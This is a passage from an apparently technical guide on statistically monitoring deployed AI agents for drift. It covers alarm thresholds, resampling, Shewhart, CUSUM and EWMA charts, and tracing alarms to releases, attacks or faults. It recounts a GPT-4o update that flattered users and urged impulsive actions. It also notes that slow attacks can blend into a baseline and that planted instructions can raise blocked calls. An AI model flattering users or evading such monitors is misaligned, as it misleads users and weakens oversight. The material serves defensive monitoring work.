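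Assuming a normal distribution reduces the amount of data needed, provided the assumption is right. Even then, a three-sigma rule based on 30 scores has an average false-alarm probability of 0.0062, more than twice the nominal rate, because the mean and standard deviation are only estimates. Some baselines will be much worse than average. If the estimated standard deviation is 15% too small, an ordinary error with 30 scores, the false-alarm probability is about 0.011.

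### When interactions depend on each other

These calculations all treat scores as independent. In practice, one customer sends several related requests, a long task produces a run of similar tool calls, and memory carries information from one session to the next. The operator therefore learns less about normal variation from a thousand such interactions than from a thousand unrelated ones.

A simple model shows by how much. Let neighbouring scores have correlation $\rho$, and let the correlation fade geometrically with distance. The variance of the average of $n$ scores is then approximately

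$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single score. At $\rho = 0.5$ it is three times the value for independent scores. An operator who monitors averages of 100 interactions and ignores the correlation will set limits at what they take to be three standard deviations. The true distance is about 1.7, and about 8% of ordinary batches will raise an alarm instead of 0.27%.

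Block resampling corrects most of this error. The operator cuts the reference record into blocks of consecutive interactions and draws blocks at random, with replacement, until they fill a batch of the size used in live monitoring. They compute the batch's score, repeat the process thousands of times, and set the threshold from the resulting spread. Each block preserves the correlation between neighbouring interactions, which would be lost if they were drawn singly. In the example, blocks of ten give an estimated variance 2.6 times the value for independent interactions, while the true variance is about three times that value. Setting limits from this estimate reduces the false-alarm rate from 8% to about 0.5%.

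Longer blocks capture more of the dependence, but the record contains fewer of them. Cutting 2,000 interactions into blocks of 500 leaves four blocks, far too few to estimate how often a rare event occurs. Zwetsloot and colleagues mention aggregation over time as another way to reduce the correlation, though it loses some information.

Data sometimes come in natural blocks, such as sessions, customers or request templates. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested a text-similarity filter on harmless replies from an email agent. The filter wrongly flagged 70 of 192, or 36.5%. Treating the replies as independent would give a 95% interval of about 30% to 43%. But they came from only 24 request templates, so Xiao resampled whole templates and got an interval of 21.9% to 51.6%, more than twice as wide. Part of the extra width comes from letting the mix of tasks vary between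 resamples.

Resampling doesn't help when the score trends even without introduced drift. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested detectors on dialogues with a scheduled drift and on dialogues that were supposed to stay stationary. The latter collapsed anyway, and for one score, no threshold met a 5% false-alarm target in most configurations. If an agent always gets worse in long conversations, the operator can compare turn 30 with turn 30 of earlier conversations, but the decline then counts as normal.

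### A calibration error that ran both ways

Even with independent data, the reference comparison has to match the live one. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj ran into this when they set thresholds for their reasoning score. Its production average covers the latest 100 runs, while its reference average covers 500 for the riskiest agents, in tier 1. They calibrate the threshold with what they call a matched bootstrap:

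1. Draw 500 runs from the reference set, with replacement, and average their vectors.
2. Independently draw 100 runs from the same set and average those.
3. Record the drift score between the two averages.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the value that 5% of the scores exceed.

Both draws come from clean runs, so the scores show how far apart the averages lie by chance. A common shortcut is to split the reference set in half and compare the halves. For tier 1, that means comparing two averages of 250 runs, whereas the live monitor compares an average of 500 with a noisier average of 100. The drift score grows with the variance of the difference between the averages, and that variance is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes. The table shows this calculation for the three tiers, each with a production window of 100 runs.

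| Risk tier | Reference runs | Half-split variance | Live variance | Effect on half-split threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | 500 | 0.008 | 0.012 | A third too low |
| 2 | 200 | 0.020 | 0.015 | A third too high |
| 3 (lowest) | 50 | 0.080 | 0.030 | About 2.7 times too high |

In Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation, the half-split threshold flagged unchanged tier 1 agents about 90% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A threshold a third too low can cause this many false alarms because the vectors have 128 components. Chance differences across that many components largely average out, so an unchanged agent's score stays close to its mean, which was above the faulty threshold.

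The error hid drift in tier 3, where the half-split threshold was 0.126. The matched bootstrap lowered the threshold to about 0.052, which is close to the predicted reduction in the table. With the lower threshold, one drifted agent that had received only a mild flag received the flag that takes an agent offline.

The correction is sound, but a test on 17 simulated agents is weak evidence of how the method would perform on real ones. The researchers injected a drift so large that the affected agents scored between 3.3 and 8.3 times their thresholds. The detector flagged none of the ten unchanged agents, but at the tolerated rates of 5%, 1% and 10% for the three tiers, a correctly calibrated detector would do the same about 55% of the time, so checking them once cannot confirm the false-alarm rate. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that their bootstrap may be optimistic when production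 runs depend on each other, and leave block resampling to future work.

### Checking the threshold on unused data

A threshold nearly always performs well on the data used to set it. Xiao set thresholds for the email filter that allowed at most three false alarms on 192 harmless calibration replies (under 2%), and none occurred. When Xiao applied the same thresholds to harmless replies to new request templates, the filter flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from another (35.9%).

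Both sets had the same broad types of task, and only the templates and record formats had changed. A random split would have put replies to the same template on both sides and could have hidden the problem. The operator should therefore hold back whole templates, customers or weeks.

Checking the false-alarm probability takes a lot of data. If 1,000 independent clean scores produce no alarm, the true probability could still be as high as 0.3%. That result is enough to confirm a 1% target but not a 0.27% target.

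Passing the false-alarm check shows only that the detector rarely raises an alarm when nothing has changed. In one experiment, *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* set thresholds on 2,000 randomly reordered records for a 5% false-alarm rate and checked them on another 2,000. The best configuration detected 6.7% of the real changes, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. An operator who sees a result like this should look for a better score, because changing the threshold won't fix the problem.

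### Watching many agents at once

A threshold that suits one agent can overwhelm the people who watch 200. If each agent produces one score an hour, the three-sigma rule gives

$$200 \times 24 \times 0.0027 \approx 13$$

false alarms a day. Just over half of Abnormal AI's respondents said it usually took at least four hours to get from detecting an anomaly to finishing the investigation and repair, according to Help Net Security. That figure covers anomalies of every kind, and a false alarm needs no repair, but 13 a day would still keep several people busy.

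The usual correction divides the tolerated number of false alarms by the number of checks. Allowing one false alarm a week across the 200 agents, which are checked 33,600 times in that period, means each check can have a false alarm probability of about 0.00003. For normally distributed scores, this raises the limit from 3 standard deviations to 4.18. The expected number of false alarms stays at one a week even if the agents' scores are correlated, although the alarms may then arrive in clusters.

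A higher threshold delays detection. The table shows how many checks, on average, a rule that looks at one score at a time takes to detect a lasting shift.

| Size of shift, in standard deviations | Limit at 3 | Limit at 4.18 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 1,360 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 68 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 8.4 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Large changes take no longer to detect, but a shift of one standard deviation now takes 57 days instead of two. The delay grows far less with a statistic that accumulates evidence. By the formula for the best achievable delay, making false alarms 91 times rarer adds only about nine checks for a shift of one standard deviation, and about 900 for a shift a tenth that size.

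When failures are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate can make most alerts false. At a 10% false-alarm rate, Naagarajan and Streif's combined detector caught 63.2% of failed runs. If 5% of all runs fail, a quarter of its alerts are correct, but if 1% fail, only 6% of them are. Halving the false-alarm rate raises those figures to 38% and 10%. Naagarajan and Streif recommend setting the threshold by how many alerts a team can handle, and using the detector to rank runs for review.

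Operators can also make each false alarm less disruptive. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj flag an agent for human review when its score passes the threshold, and take it offline only if the score exceeds 1.5 times the threshold or the flag stays unresolved for too long. Operators could also set different thresholds for different callers, and accept more false alarms where a missed attack would do the most harm.

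### Agents with no history

A new agent has no clean history to use as a baseline, so the operator has to create one. Before launch, they can run the agent on a varied set of realistic tasks and have people check the results. Test tasks are rarely as messy as real ones, and the agent's memory is still empty during testing, so the first weeks of live traffic will probably look unusual even if nothing is wrong.

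A team can also use the baseline of a similar agent on the same task, although a threshold tuned on one model may not suit another. An agent that exists only for a single job never builds up a history of its own, so a baseline shared across jobs of that type may be the only choice. A security chief quoted by Help Net Security gave the example of AI activity that lasts 30 seconds on a virtual machine, where the team can see the network traffic but struggles to tell which agent produced it.

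A small reference set is enough to decide which runs to read first. When Naagarajan and Streif cut theirs from 21 successful runs to three, the AUC of the activation score fell only from 0.842 to 0.803. But three runs are too few to estimate where the top 1% of normal scores begins, so early alarm limits should be wider. If scores are independent and normally distributed, limits set 4.3 estimated standard deviations from the mean after ten scores, and 3.3 after thirty, keep the average false-alarm probability at 0.0027.

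Wide alarm limits miss more drift, so while they are in place, people should review a larger share of the agent's work and rely more on the separate counters for dangerous actions. As clean runs accumulate, the operator can narrow the limits and replace the borrowed baseline with the agent's own. The operator should decide in advance when to stop updating the baseline, because otherwise a slow attack can gradually become part of it.

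## Detecting sudden spikes

The simplest drift detector tests each batch of interactions on its own. It is poor at finding small changes, but a spike is large enough to show in a single batch, and earlier normal batches cannot dilute it. Walter Shewhart developed the method at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s, and IEEE's *Control charts* describes it as the foundation of statistical process control. On a Shewhart chart, the operator plots the score $x_t$ of each batch in time order, with a centre line at the baseline mean and limits $k$ baseline standard deviations above and below it. With the usual choice of $k = 3$, this is the three-sigma rule.

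### A worked example with blocked tool calls

Suppose a filter checks each tool call an agent makes and blocks those that break the operator's rules. During the reference period it blocked 2% of calls. The operator counts blocked calls in batches of 200, so the mean is $200 \times 0.02 = 4$ and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{200 \times 0.02 \times 0.98} = 1.98.$$

The upper limit is $4 + 3 \times 1.98 = 9.94$, so the chart raises an alarm at 10 or more blocked calls. The lower limit is below zero, so no count can fall below it.

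For a normal distribution, a score exceeds the upper limit with probability 0.00135, or once in about 740 batches. But counts of rare events are skewed, with a longer tail on the high side. If calls are independent, the exact binomial probability of a false alarm is

$$1 - \sum_{j=0}^{9} \binom{200}{j}\, 0.02^{\,j}\, 0.98^{\,200-j} \approx 0.0075,$$

or once in about 134 batches. At one batch an hour, the operator would expect a false alarm every month and get one every five or six days.

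SPC for Excel's *Small Sample Case for p and np Control Charts* warns against the normal formula when the expected count is below 5, as it is here. Even with batches of 1,000 calls and an expected count of 20, the true probability of a false alarm is about 0.0024, nearly twice the nominal figure. Choosing the alarm count from binomial probabilities is safer. The table compares an alarm at 10 with one at 11.

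| True share of calls blocked | Chance of an alarm per batch, at 10 or more | At 11 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | 0.75% | 0.25% |
| 3% | 8% | 4% |
| 5% | 55% | 42% |
| 8% | 96% | 93% |

Moving the alarm from 10 to 11 makes false alarms three times rarer and only slightly slows detection of a rise to 8%. However, even with the alarm at 10, the chart takes 12 batches on average to detect a rise to 3%. An operator who cares about changes that small needs a method that adds up evidence across batches, such as CUSUM.

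The chart also cannot detect a fall in the rate. *A heuristic method for obtaining quasi ARL-unbiased p-Charts* (Argoti and Carrión García, 2018) discusses a related defect of charts for skewed counts, called average-run-length bias. After some changes, a chart with this defect takes longer to raise an alarm than it would if nothing had changed. Here, a drop from 2% to 1% makes alarms rarer, even though a drop can mean that the filter has stopped working and blocks nothing. The operator can add a rule that raises an alarm after two empty batches in a row. An unchanged agent has an empty batch 1.8% of the time, but two in a row only about once in 3,300 batches.

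All of these figures assume that blocked calls are independent of each other, which often isn't true of agents. If an agent retries every blocked call once and the filter blocks it again, blocked calls come in pairs, and five separate incidents are enough to produce ten of them. With 2% of calls still blocked overall, the false-alarm probability rises to about 5% per batch. Counting a blocked call and its retries as one incident avoids this.

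### Choosing the length of a batch

A long batch dilutes a brief burst, while a short one contains so few events that a high count can occur by chance. The next table shows both effects for the same filter. At every batch length, the alarm count keeps false alarms to roughly one in every 80,000 to 105,000 calls. The burst lasts 50 calls, of which 20% are blocked, and falls within one batch. The lasting change is a rise in the block rate from 2% to 4%.

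| Calls per batch | Alarm count | Chance of catching the burst | Chance of catching the lasting rise within 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 95% | 25% |
| 200 | 11 | 77% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 31 | 38% | 94% |

No single length does well in both columns, so an operator worried about both brief bursts and lasting changes could run two charts and allow each one half of the tolerated false alarms.

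The 95% for short batches is optimistic, because a burst of 50 calls rarely lines up exactly with a batch of 50. If the burst is split evenly between two batches, the chance of catching it falls to about 73%. A window that moves forward a few calls at a time avoids such splits, but it makes many more comparisons, so the count that triggers an alarm must be higher to keep the same false-alarm rate.

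An agent that makes 200 calls a day takes five days to finish a 1,000-call batch, so an operator who checks only at the end of each batch would not learn of a spike on Monday until Friday. For dangerous actions, the operator should check the count after every call and raise the alarm as soon as it reaches the limit.

### Old spikes in the baseline

Cleaning the reference data removes the spikes that somebody recognised. Any that remain raise both the mean and the standard deviation, and can hide later ones. Take twelve baseline batches with these counts of blocked calls:

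$$1,\ 2,\ 3,\ 3,\ 4,\ 4,\ 5,\ 5,\ 6,\ 7,\ 20,\ 24.$$

Without the two old spikes, the mean is 4, the standard deviation is 1.8 and the upper limit is about 9.5. With them, the mean is 7, the standard deviation is 7.2 and the limit is almost 29. A new batch with 20 blocked calls, five times the normal number, would raise no alarm, and neither old spike would stand out if the operator went back to check. NIST calls this masking, where several outliers distort a test so much that it flags none of them, and recommends plotting the data as well as testing it.

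A robust score replaces the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD). To find the MAD, the operator takes each baseline value's distance from the median, ignoring the sign, and then takes the median of those distances. The score is

$$r_t = \frac{x_t - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}.$$

The constant makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the data are normally distributed. In the example, the median is 4.5 and the MAD is 1.5, so a batch with 20 blocked calls scores 7.0. The ordinary score, calculated from the contaminated mean and standard deviation, is 1.8. The two old spikes have little effect on the robust score because they would be the two highest values whether they were 20 and 24 or 200 and 240.

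This protection requires more data. On clean, normally distributed data, the MAD needs about 2.7 times as many scores as the standard deviation to estimate the spread equally precisely. The MAD also fails on very rare events. If an agent deletes nothing in most batches, the median and the MAD are both zero, and the score can't be computed because it divides by zero. Deletions need a plain count with an exact probability limit instead.

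A robust baseline does not correct for the time of day. *Descriptive Statistics-Based Methods for Outlier Detection in Time Series* gives the example of a temperature of 75°F, which is unremarkable over a whole year but abnormal in January. Similarly, 300 tool calls in an hour may be normal at noon but alarming at 3 a.m., so an operator with enough data should compare each hour with the same hour on earlier days.

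### Spikes across several scores

A sudden rise in cost might be a runaway agent or just a busy morning. The number of completed tasks helps tell them apart, because in normal operation cost and completed tasks rise together. The Mahalanobis distance takes such relationships into account. For two scores that lie $a$ and $b$ standard deviations from their means and have a normal correlation of $\rho$, it is

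$$D^2 = \frac{a^2 - 2\rho ab + b^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

Suppose the correlation $\rho$ between cost and completed tasks is 0.8. $D^2$ is 4.4 if both rise by two standard deviations, but 40 if cost rises by two and completed tasks fall by two. For two normal scores, a limit of 9.2 gives a 1% false-alarm rate, so only the second case would raise an alarm, even though both scores are within their own three-sigma limits.

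*Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) combines this distance with an adaptive baseline. The method groups more than ten measurements into five scores, covering capability, robustness, safety, human interaction and economic impact. It standardises each measurement against a rolling window of 80 observations by default. It raises an alarm when one score moves too far from its own recent average, or when the combination of all five is unusual. Shukla tested the method on simulated workflows with four kinds of injected fault, including a cost spike, defined as a sudden increase in tool use.

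For goal drift, where agents depart from their specification, the method took an average of 5.6 seconds to raise an alarm, compared with 12.3 seconds for fixed thresholds, and its false-positive rate was 0.9% instead of 4.5%. Shukla shows the result for cost spikes only as a bar in a chart, without giving a number. The 6.7-second improvement for goal drift is also inconsistent with the paper's reported improvement of 2.3 to 3.9 seconds across all fault types. Shukla does not report the detection rate that goes with the low false-positive rate, and when the method had to detect 95% of faults, the false-positive rate rose to 7.5%. Shukla also collected 8,400 events from a working office assistant and had two people label the anomalies, but does not report separate results for these events.

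*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites Shukla's work as showing faster detection for all four fault types. This overstates the evidence for cost spikes, which is a single bar in a chart, based on ten simulated runs.

The adaptive baseline is weak on spikes that last, because each new score makes up a quarter of the average it is compared with. If a score jumps by six standard deviations and stays there, its distance from the average is 4.5 on the first observation, 3.4 on the second and 2.5 on the third. With limits at three standard deviations, the alarm stops after two observations even though the fault continues, and a lasting jump of less than four standard deviations would never raise an alarm. Operators using such a method should keep an alarm open until somebody closes it, and run a fixed baseline alongside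 the adaptive one.

### Release, attack or fault

When a spike raises an alarm, the operator needs to know whether to roll back a release, shut out an attacker or repair a broken component. The quickest place to look is the change record, which should list every change to models, prompts, tools, filters and routing. The deployment system should sign each entry so that an attacker cannot add a fake release to explain the alarm.

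If a team releases often, a release shortly before an alarm is weak evidence that the release caused it. With 20 releases a week at random times, there is a 94% chance that at least one fell in the 24 hours before any given alarm, compared with 13% for one release a week. A gradual rollout gives much better evidence. If the blocked-call rate rises on the servers that have the new version and stays at 2% on the rest, the release is almost certainly responsible.

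The operator can also replay old inputs. Richard and colleagues describe tools that record everything an agent receives during a run, including replies from the model and its tools, so that the operator can later reconstruct the run using recorded replies instead of live ones. To test a new version, the operator has to let the model generate new replies but can still feed it the recorded tool results, which also prevents the replay from issuing every refund twice. Each input needs several replays because an agent's behaviour varies between runs.

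Comparing versions completes the test. The operator runs the old and new versions on inputs from before and after the alarm:

| | Inputs from before the alarm | Inputs from after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | Normal (the baseline) | High if the inputs are responsible |
| New version | High if the release is responsible | High (the alarm) |

If the old version blocks 2% of calls on old inputs and 8% on new ones, rolling back won't help, because the change in inputs caused the spike. The cause may be an attack, a new customer with unusual requests, or a broken tool that returns nonsense. If most of the blocked calls come from one account or follow the same retrieved document, the operator should check those inputs for planted instructions.

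If the new version behaves normally on old inputs and the old version behaves normally on new ones, the new version may be mishandling a new kind of request, or the cause may be something the replay did not reproduce, such as the agent's memory or a fault in one group of servers. Richard and colleagues note that a replay is only as faithful as the interactions it captured. They also describe keeping a frozen copy of the approved system, with its original memory, and periodically sending it a sample of live inputs. If the copy and the live agent respond differently, the live agent's accumulated memory is one possible cause.

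An attack can start on the same day as a release, so even when a release is a plausible cause, the alarm should stay open until a replay shows that the release accounts for most of the rise.

### Three cases from deployed systems

OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of sudden changes in their own products. The table gives the time from each change to the first fix.

| Change | Began | First fix | Days |
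|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update that flattered users | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | 3 |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Corrupted words in Claude's replies | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Claude's word-selection bug | 26 August 2025 | 4 September | 9 |
| Claude Code's default reasoning lowered | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Claude Code's earlier reasoning discarded | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
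| Claude Code told to keep answers short | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it too eager to please. The model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The standard evaluations looked good before launch, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy and launched the update based on the positive evaluation and trial results.

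The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The case shows how quickly a company can react, but it provides little evidence about any detector because OpenAI does not give a threshold or say which signal was decisive. It also shows the danger of monitoring a score in only one direction. If users enjoy flattery, approval rises, so an alarm set for falling approval will not go off.

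Anthropic's faults in 2025 took much longer to find. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a routing error on 5 August sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing increased the number of misrouted requests, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of them. Suppose users complain about 1% of normal replies and 5% of misrouted ones, and the company sees 10,000 replies an hour. With normal routing, the mean is 100 complaints an hour, and the control chart's upper limit is 130. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the expected count is 103, too small a rise to distinguish from normal variation. With 16% misrouted, the expected count is 164, well above the limit.

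Complaints spiked on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the spike with a routine load-balancing change. Diagnosis was harder because two other bugs were causing different symptoms on different platforms at the time, and because privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic's evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

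Splitting the complaints by server would probably have helped. Routing was "sticky", so a user sent to the wrong server was likely to return there, and the bad replies were concentrated among some users. Thai or Chinese characters in some answers to English questions were an even clearer sign of corruption, and a simple count of unexpected characters could have caught those replies. Anthropic has since added such a test to its deployment process.

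The 2026 case concerns the three changes to Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks." Anthropic began investigating reports in early March, but its evaluations and staff use did not at first reproduce the problems. An unrelated change to the display of reasoning hid the discarded-reasoning bug in most command-line sessions, and finding the bug's cause took more than a week. To test the instruction to keep answers short, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and compared the versions, much as described above.

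The discarded-reasoning bug also made the system reprocess text, because each request that dropped earlier reasoning no longer matched the stored copy of the conversation. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out faster than expected. A chart of reprocessed text per request might have shown a jump on 26 March if it included only sessions that had been idle for over an hour. On a chart of all sessions, the many unaffected ones would have made the jump smaller.

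## Detecting small shifts that last

The control chart for blocked tool calls took 12 batches on average to detect a rise from 2% to 3%. That rise is only about one standard deviation, so most batches after the change still look ordinary. Small shifts like this can do harm for a long time. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study that followed seven models for predicting kidney injury over nine years. The models kept ranking patients by risk about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the real outcomes.

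Adding batches together makes such a shift visible. If every score is one standard deviation too high, the total of nine scores is nine standard deviations above its expected value, while random variation typically moves the total by only about three. A shift half as large needs 36 scores to stand out equally. The excess grows in proportion to the number of scores, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number.

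The sum should start when the change does, but nobody knows when that is. If an operator sums every score since launch, the total has a standard deviation of 100 after 10,000 ordinary scores, and a one-sigma shift would then take about 300 more scores to stand out.

### The cumulative sum

E. S. Page solved this problem in 1954 with the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. Suppose each score $z_t$ is standardised, so that it normally has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the operator wants to detect a rise in the mean to $\delta$. If the scores are normally distributed, the evidence that one score provides for the rise is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the score is with the rise and without it:

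$$\log\frac{f_\delta(z_t)}{f_0(z_t)} = \delta z_t - \frac{\delta^2}{2} = \delta\left(z_t - \frac{\delta}{2}\right).$$

A score above $\delta/2$ is evidence for the rise, and a score below it is evidence against. For independent scores, the evidence that the rise began at observation $j$ is the sum of these terms from $j$ to now. Since $j$ is unknown, CUSUM uses whichever starting point gives the largest sum, or zero if every sum is negative. Dividing by $\delta$ and writing $k$ for $\delta/2$ gives

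$$C_t = \max\left(0,\ \max_{j \le t} \sum_{s=j}^{t} (z_s - k)\right).$$

There is no need to try every starting point again at each step. The best sum ending at $t$ either extends the best sum ending at $t-1$ or starts afresh at $t$, so

$$C_t = \max(0,\ C_{t-1} + z_t - k), \qquad C_0 = 0.$$

The chart raises an alarm when $C_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. To detect falls as well, the operator runs a second sum with $-z_t$ in place of $z_t$.

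The next table shows the upper sum for ten invented scores, with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$. The mean rises after the third score.

| Observation | Score $z_t$ | $z_t - 0.5$ | $C_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.1 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 4.0 |
| 8 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
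| 10 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 5.5 (alarm) |

No score comes near the three-sigma limit, but the sum passes 5 at the tenth observation. The low score at observation 8 delays the alarm but does not cancel the earlier evidence.

The chart also gives a rough date and size for the change. The sum was last at zero at observation 2, so the estimated start of the rise is observation 3, which is one observation too early. To estimate the size, the textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* divides the sum by the number of observations since it left zero, then adds $k$. Here that gives $0.5 + 5.5/8 \approx 1.2$ standard deviations. An operator can look up the estimated date in the change record, which is useful when the alarm comes days after the release that caused it.

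### What k and h do

The chart subtracts the allowance $k$ from every score, which pulls the sum back towards zero while nothing has changed. After a shift of $\delta$, the sum climbs by $\delta - k$ per observation on average, so the detection delay is roughly $h/(\delta - k)$. For a one-sigma shift with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, the delay is about ten observations.

Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, notes that $k = \delta/2$ gives the shortest average delay for a shift of $\delta$ among all charts with the same run length before the change. A smaller $k$ suits smaller shifts but makes the chart slower to detect large ones. By a standard approximation, the chart with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$ takes about 350 observations to detect the step of 0.1 standard deviations in the table of three shapes of change. A chart tuned to that step, with $k = 0.05$ and $h$ raised to 19 to keep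 false alarms equally rare, takes about 230. But the tuned chart needs 21 observations instead of 10 for a shift of one standard deviation, and about 7 instead of 2.6 for a shift of three. Tuning for very small shifts is therefore worthwhile only when they are the main concern.

The threshold $h$ sets how much evidence an alarm requires. With $k = 0.5$, each extra unit of $h$ makes false alarms nearly three times rarer and adds two observations to the delay in detecting a one-sigma shift. This makes CUSUM well suited to large fleets. If 200 agents together are allowed one false alarm a week, a rule applied to single scores takes 1,360 checks to detect a one-sigma shift. CUSUM with $h$ at about 9.3 meets the same limit and takes about 19 checks.

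An operator who has just fixed a fault may want a more sensitive chart for a while, in case the fix did not work. The textbook chapter describes a "head start", which begins both sums at $h/2$ instead of zero. If a one-sigma shift is still present, the average delay in detecting it falls from 10.4 observations to 6.4. If the fix worked, the average number of observations before a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430.

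### Weighted averages and adaptive windows

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) also accumulates evidence, but gradually forgets old scores. With a weight $w$ between 0 and 1,

$$E_t = w z_t + (1-w)E_{t-1}, \qquad E_0 = 0,$$

and the chart raises an alarm when $E_t$ moves further from zero than $L\sqrt{w/(2-w)}$, where $L$ plays the part that the number of standard deviations plays on a Shewhart chart. Unlike Shukla's adaptive method, an EWMA chart compares the moving average itself with a fixed baseline, so a lasting shift keeps the alarm on.

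The operator chooses $w$. At $w = 1$, only the latest score counts, and the result is a Shewhart chart. Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, computed the best weight for each size of shift. With an average run length of 500, the best weight is 0.05 for a shift of half a standard deviation, between 0.12 and 0.15 for a shift of one, and about 0.7 for a shift of three.

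An EWMA detects an upward shift more slowly if the average is near its lower limit when the shift begins, because it has to climb back first. Lucas and Saccucci found that a one-sigma shift takes 13.3 observations to detect in this worst case, instead of 10.1. CUSUM mostly avoids this delay, but an EWMA is easier to read because its current value estimates the current level of the score.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent scores and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the two means differ by more than chance would explain, it reports a change and drops the older part, so the window grows while behaviour is stable and shrinks after a change. The operator chooses only how strict the comparison is and doesn't need to set a reference period or a target shift.

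That convenience makes ADWIN less sensitive. Its basic test assumes only that scores are independent and lie between 0 and 1. With its strictness parameter at 0.002, the means of two 1,000-score halves have to differ by about 0.12 to trigger an alarm, so it would miss a block rate that rose from 2% to 3%. A version that takes the observed variance into account can detect smaller shifts, but is still conservative. ADWIN's baseline also adapts, so soon after an alarm it treats the new behaviour as normal. It suits scores whose ordinary level moves for legitimate reasons, such as traffic volume, better than scores that should stay constant.

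### Comparing the delays

The next table gives the average number of observations until an alarm. The Shewhart chart has three-sigma limits, the CUSUM is two-sided with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, and the EWMA has $w = 0.133$ and $L = 2.856$. With these settings, the EWMA and the CUSUM have the same average when nothing has changed.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
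| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 | 116 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 33 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

The EWMA figures come from Lucas and Saccucci, whose CUSUM figures match the textbook chapter's wherever the two overlap. The Shewhart column follows directly from the normal distribution. The comparison slightly favours the Shewhart chart because its limits allow more false alarms than the other charts do. When Lucas and Saccucci widened those limits to 3.09 standard deviations, for an average run length of 500, the chart's delay for a one-sigma shift rose to 54.6.

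CUSUM and EWMA both suit small changes that last, and they differ so little that Lucas and Saccucci advise a team to keep whichever it already uses. A Shewhart chart is better for large changes, especially brief ones. A single batch four standard deviations too high adds only 3.5 to the CUSUM, which usually isn't enough to trigger an alarm, and the sum falls back over the next few batches.

An agent can undergo both kinds of change, so it makes sense to run a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM together on the same score. But their false alarms add up. With the settings in the table, the combined run length would fall, though it would stay above 200. For a Shewhart chart combined with an EWMA, Lucas and Saccucci suggest widening the Shewhart limits to between 4 and 4.5 standard deviations. At 4, the Shewhart chart adds only one false alarm in about 16,000 observations and still has a 98% chance of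 catching a one-batch spike of six standard deviations, but it misses most brief spikes of three.

The row for a shift of 0.25 also shows how much CUSUM depends on an accurate baseline. If the operator's estimate of the normal mean is off by a quarter of a standard deviation, an unchanged agent looks like one that has shifted by that amount. Because CUSUM accumulates this error, it then raises a false alarm every 139 observations on average instead of every 465. The Shewhart chart's run length falls only from 370 to 281. An error at least this large occurs about 17% of the time with 30 baseline scores and almost never with 370 scores.

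All these figures assume independent, normally distributed scores. CUSUM also accumulates the correlation between an agent's neighbouring interactions, so the operator should set $h$ from the clean record. The operator can use block resampling to generate many artificial streams from that record, then raise $h$ until the average time to an alarm on those streams reaches the target.

### Betting against the baseline

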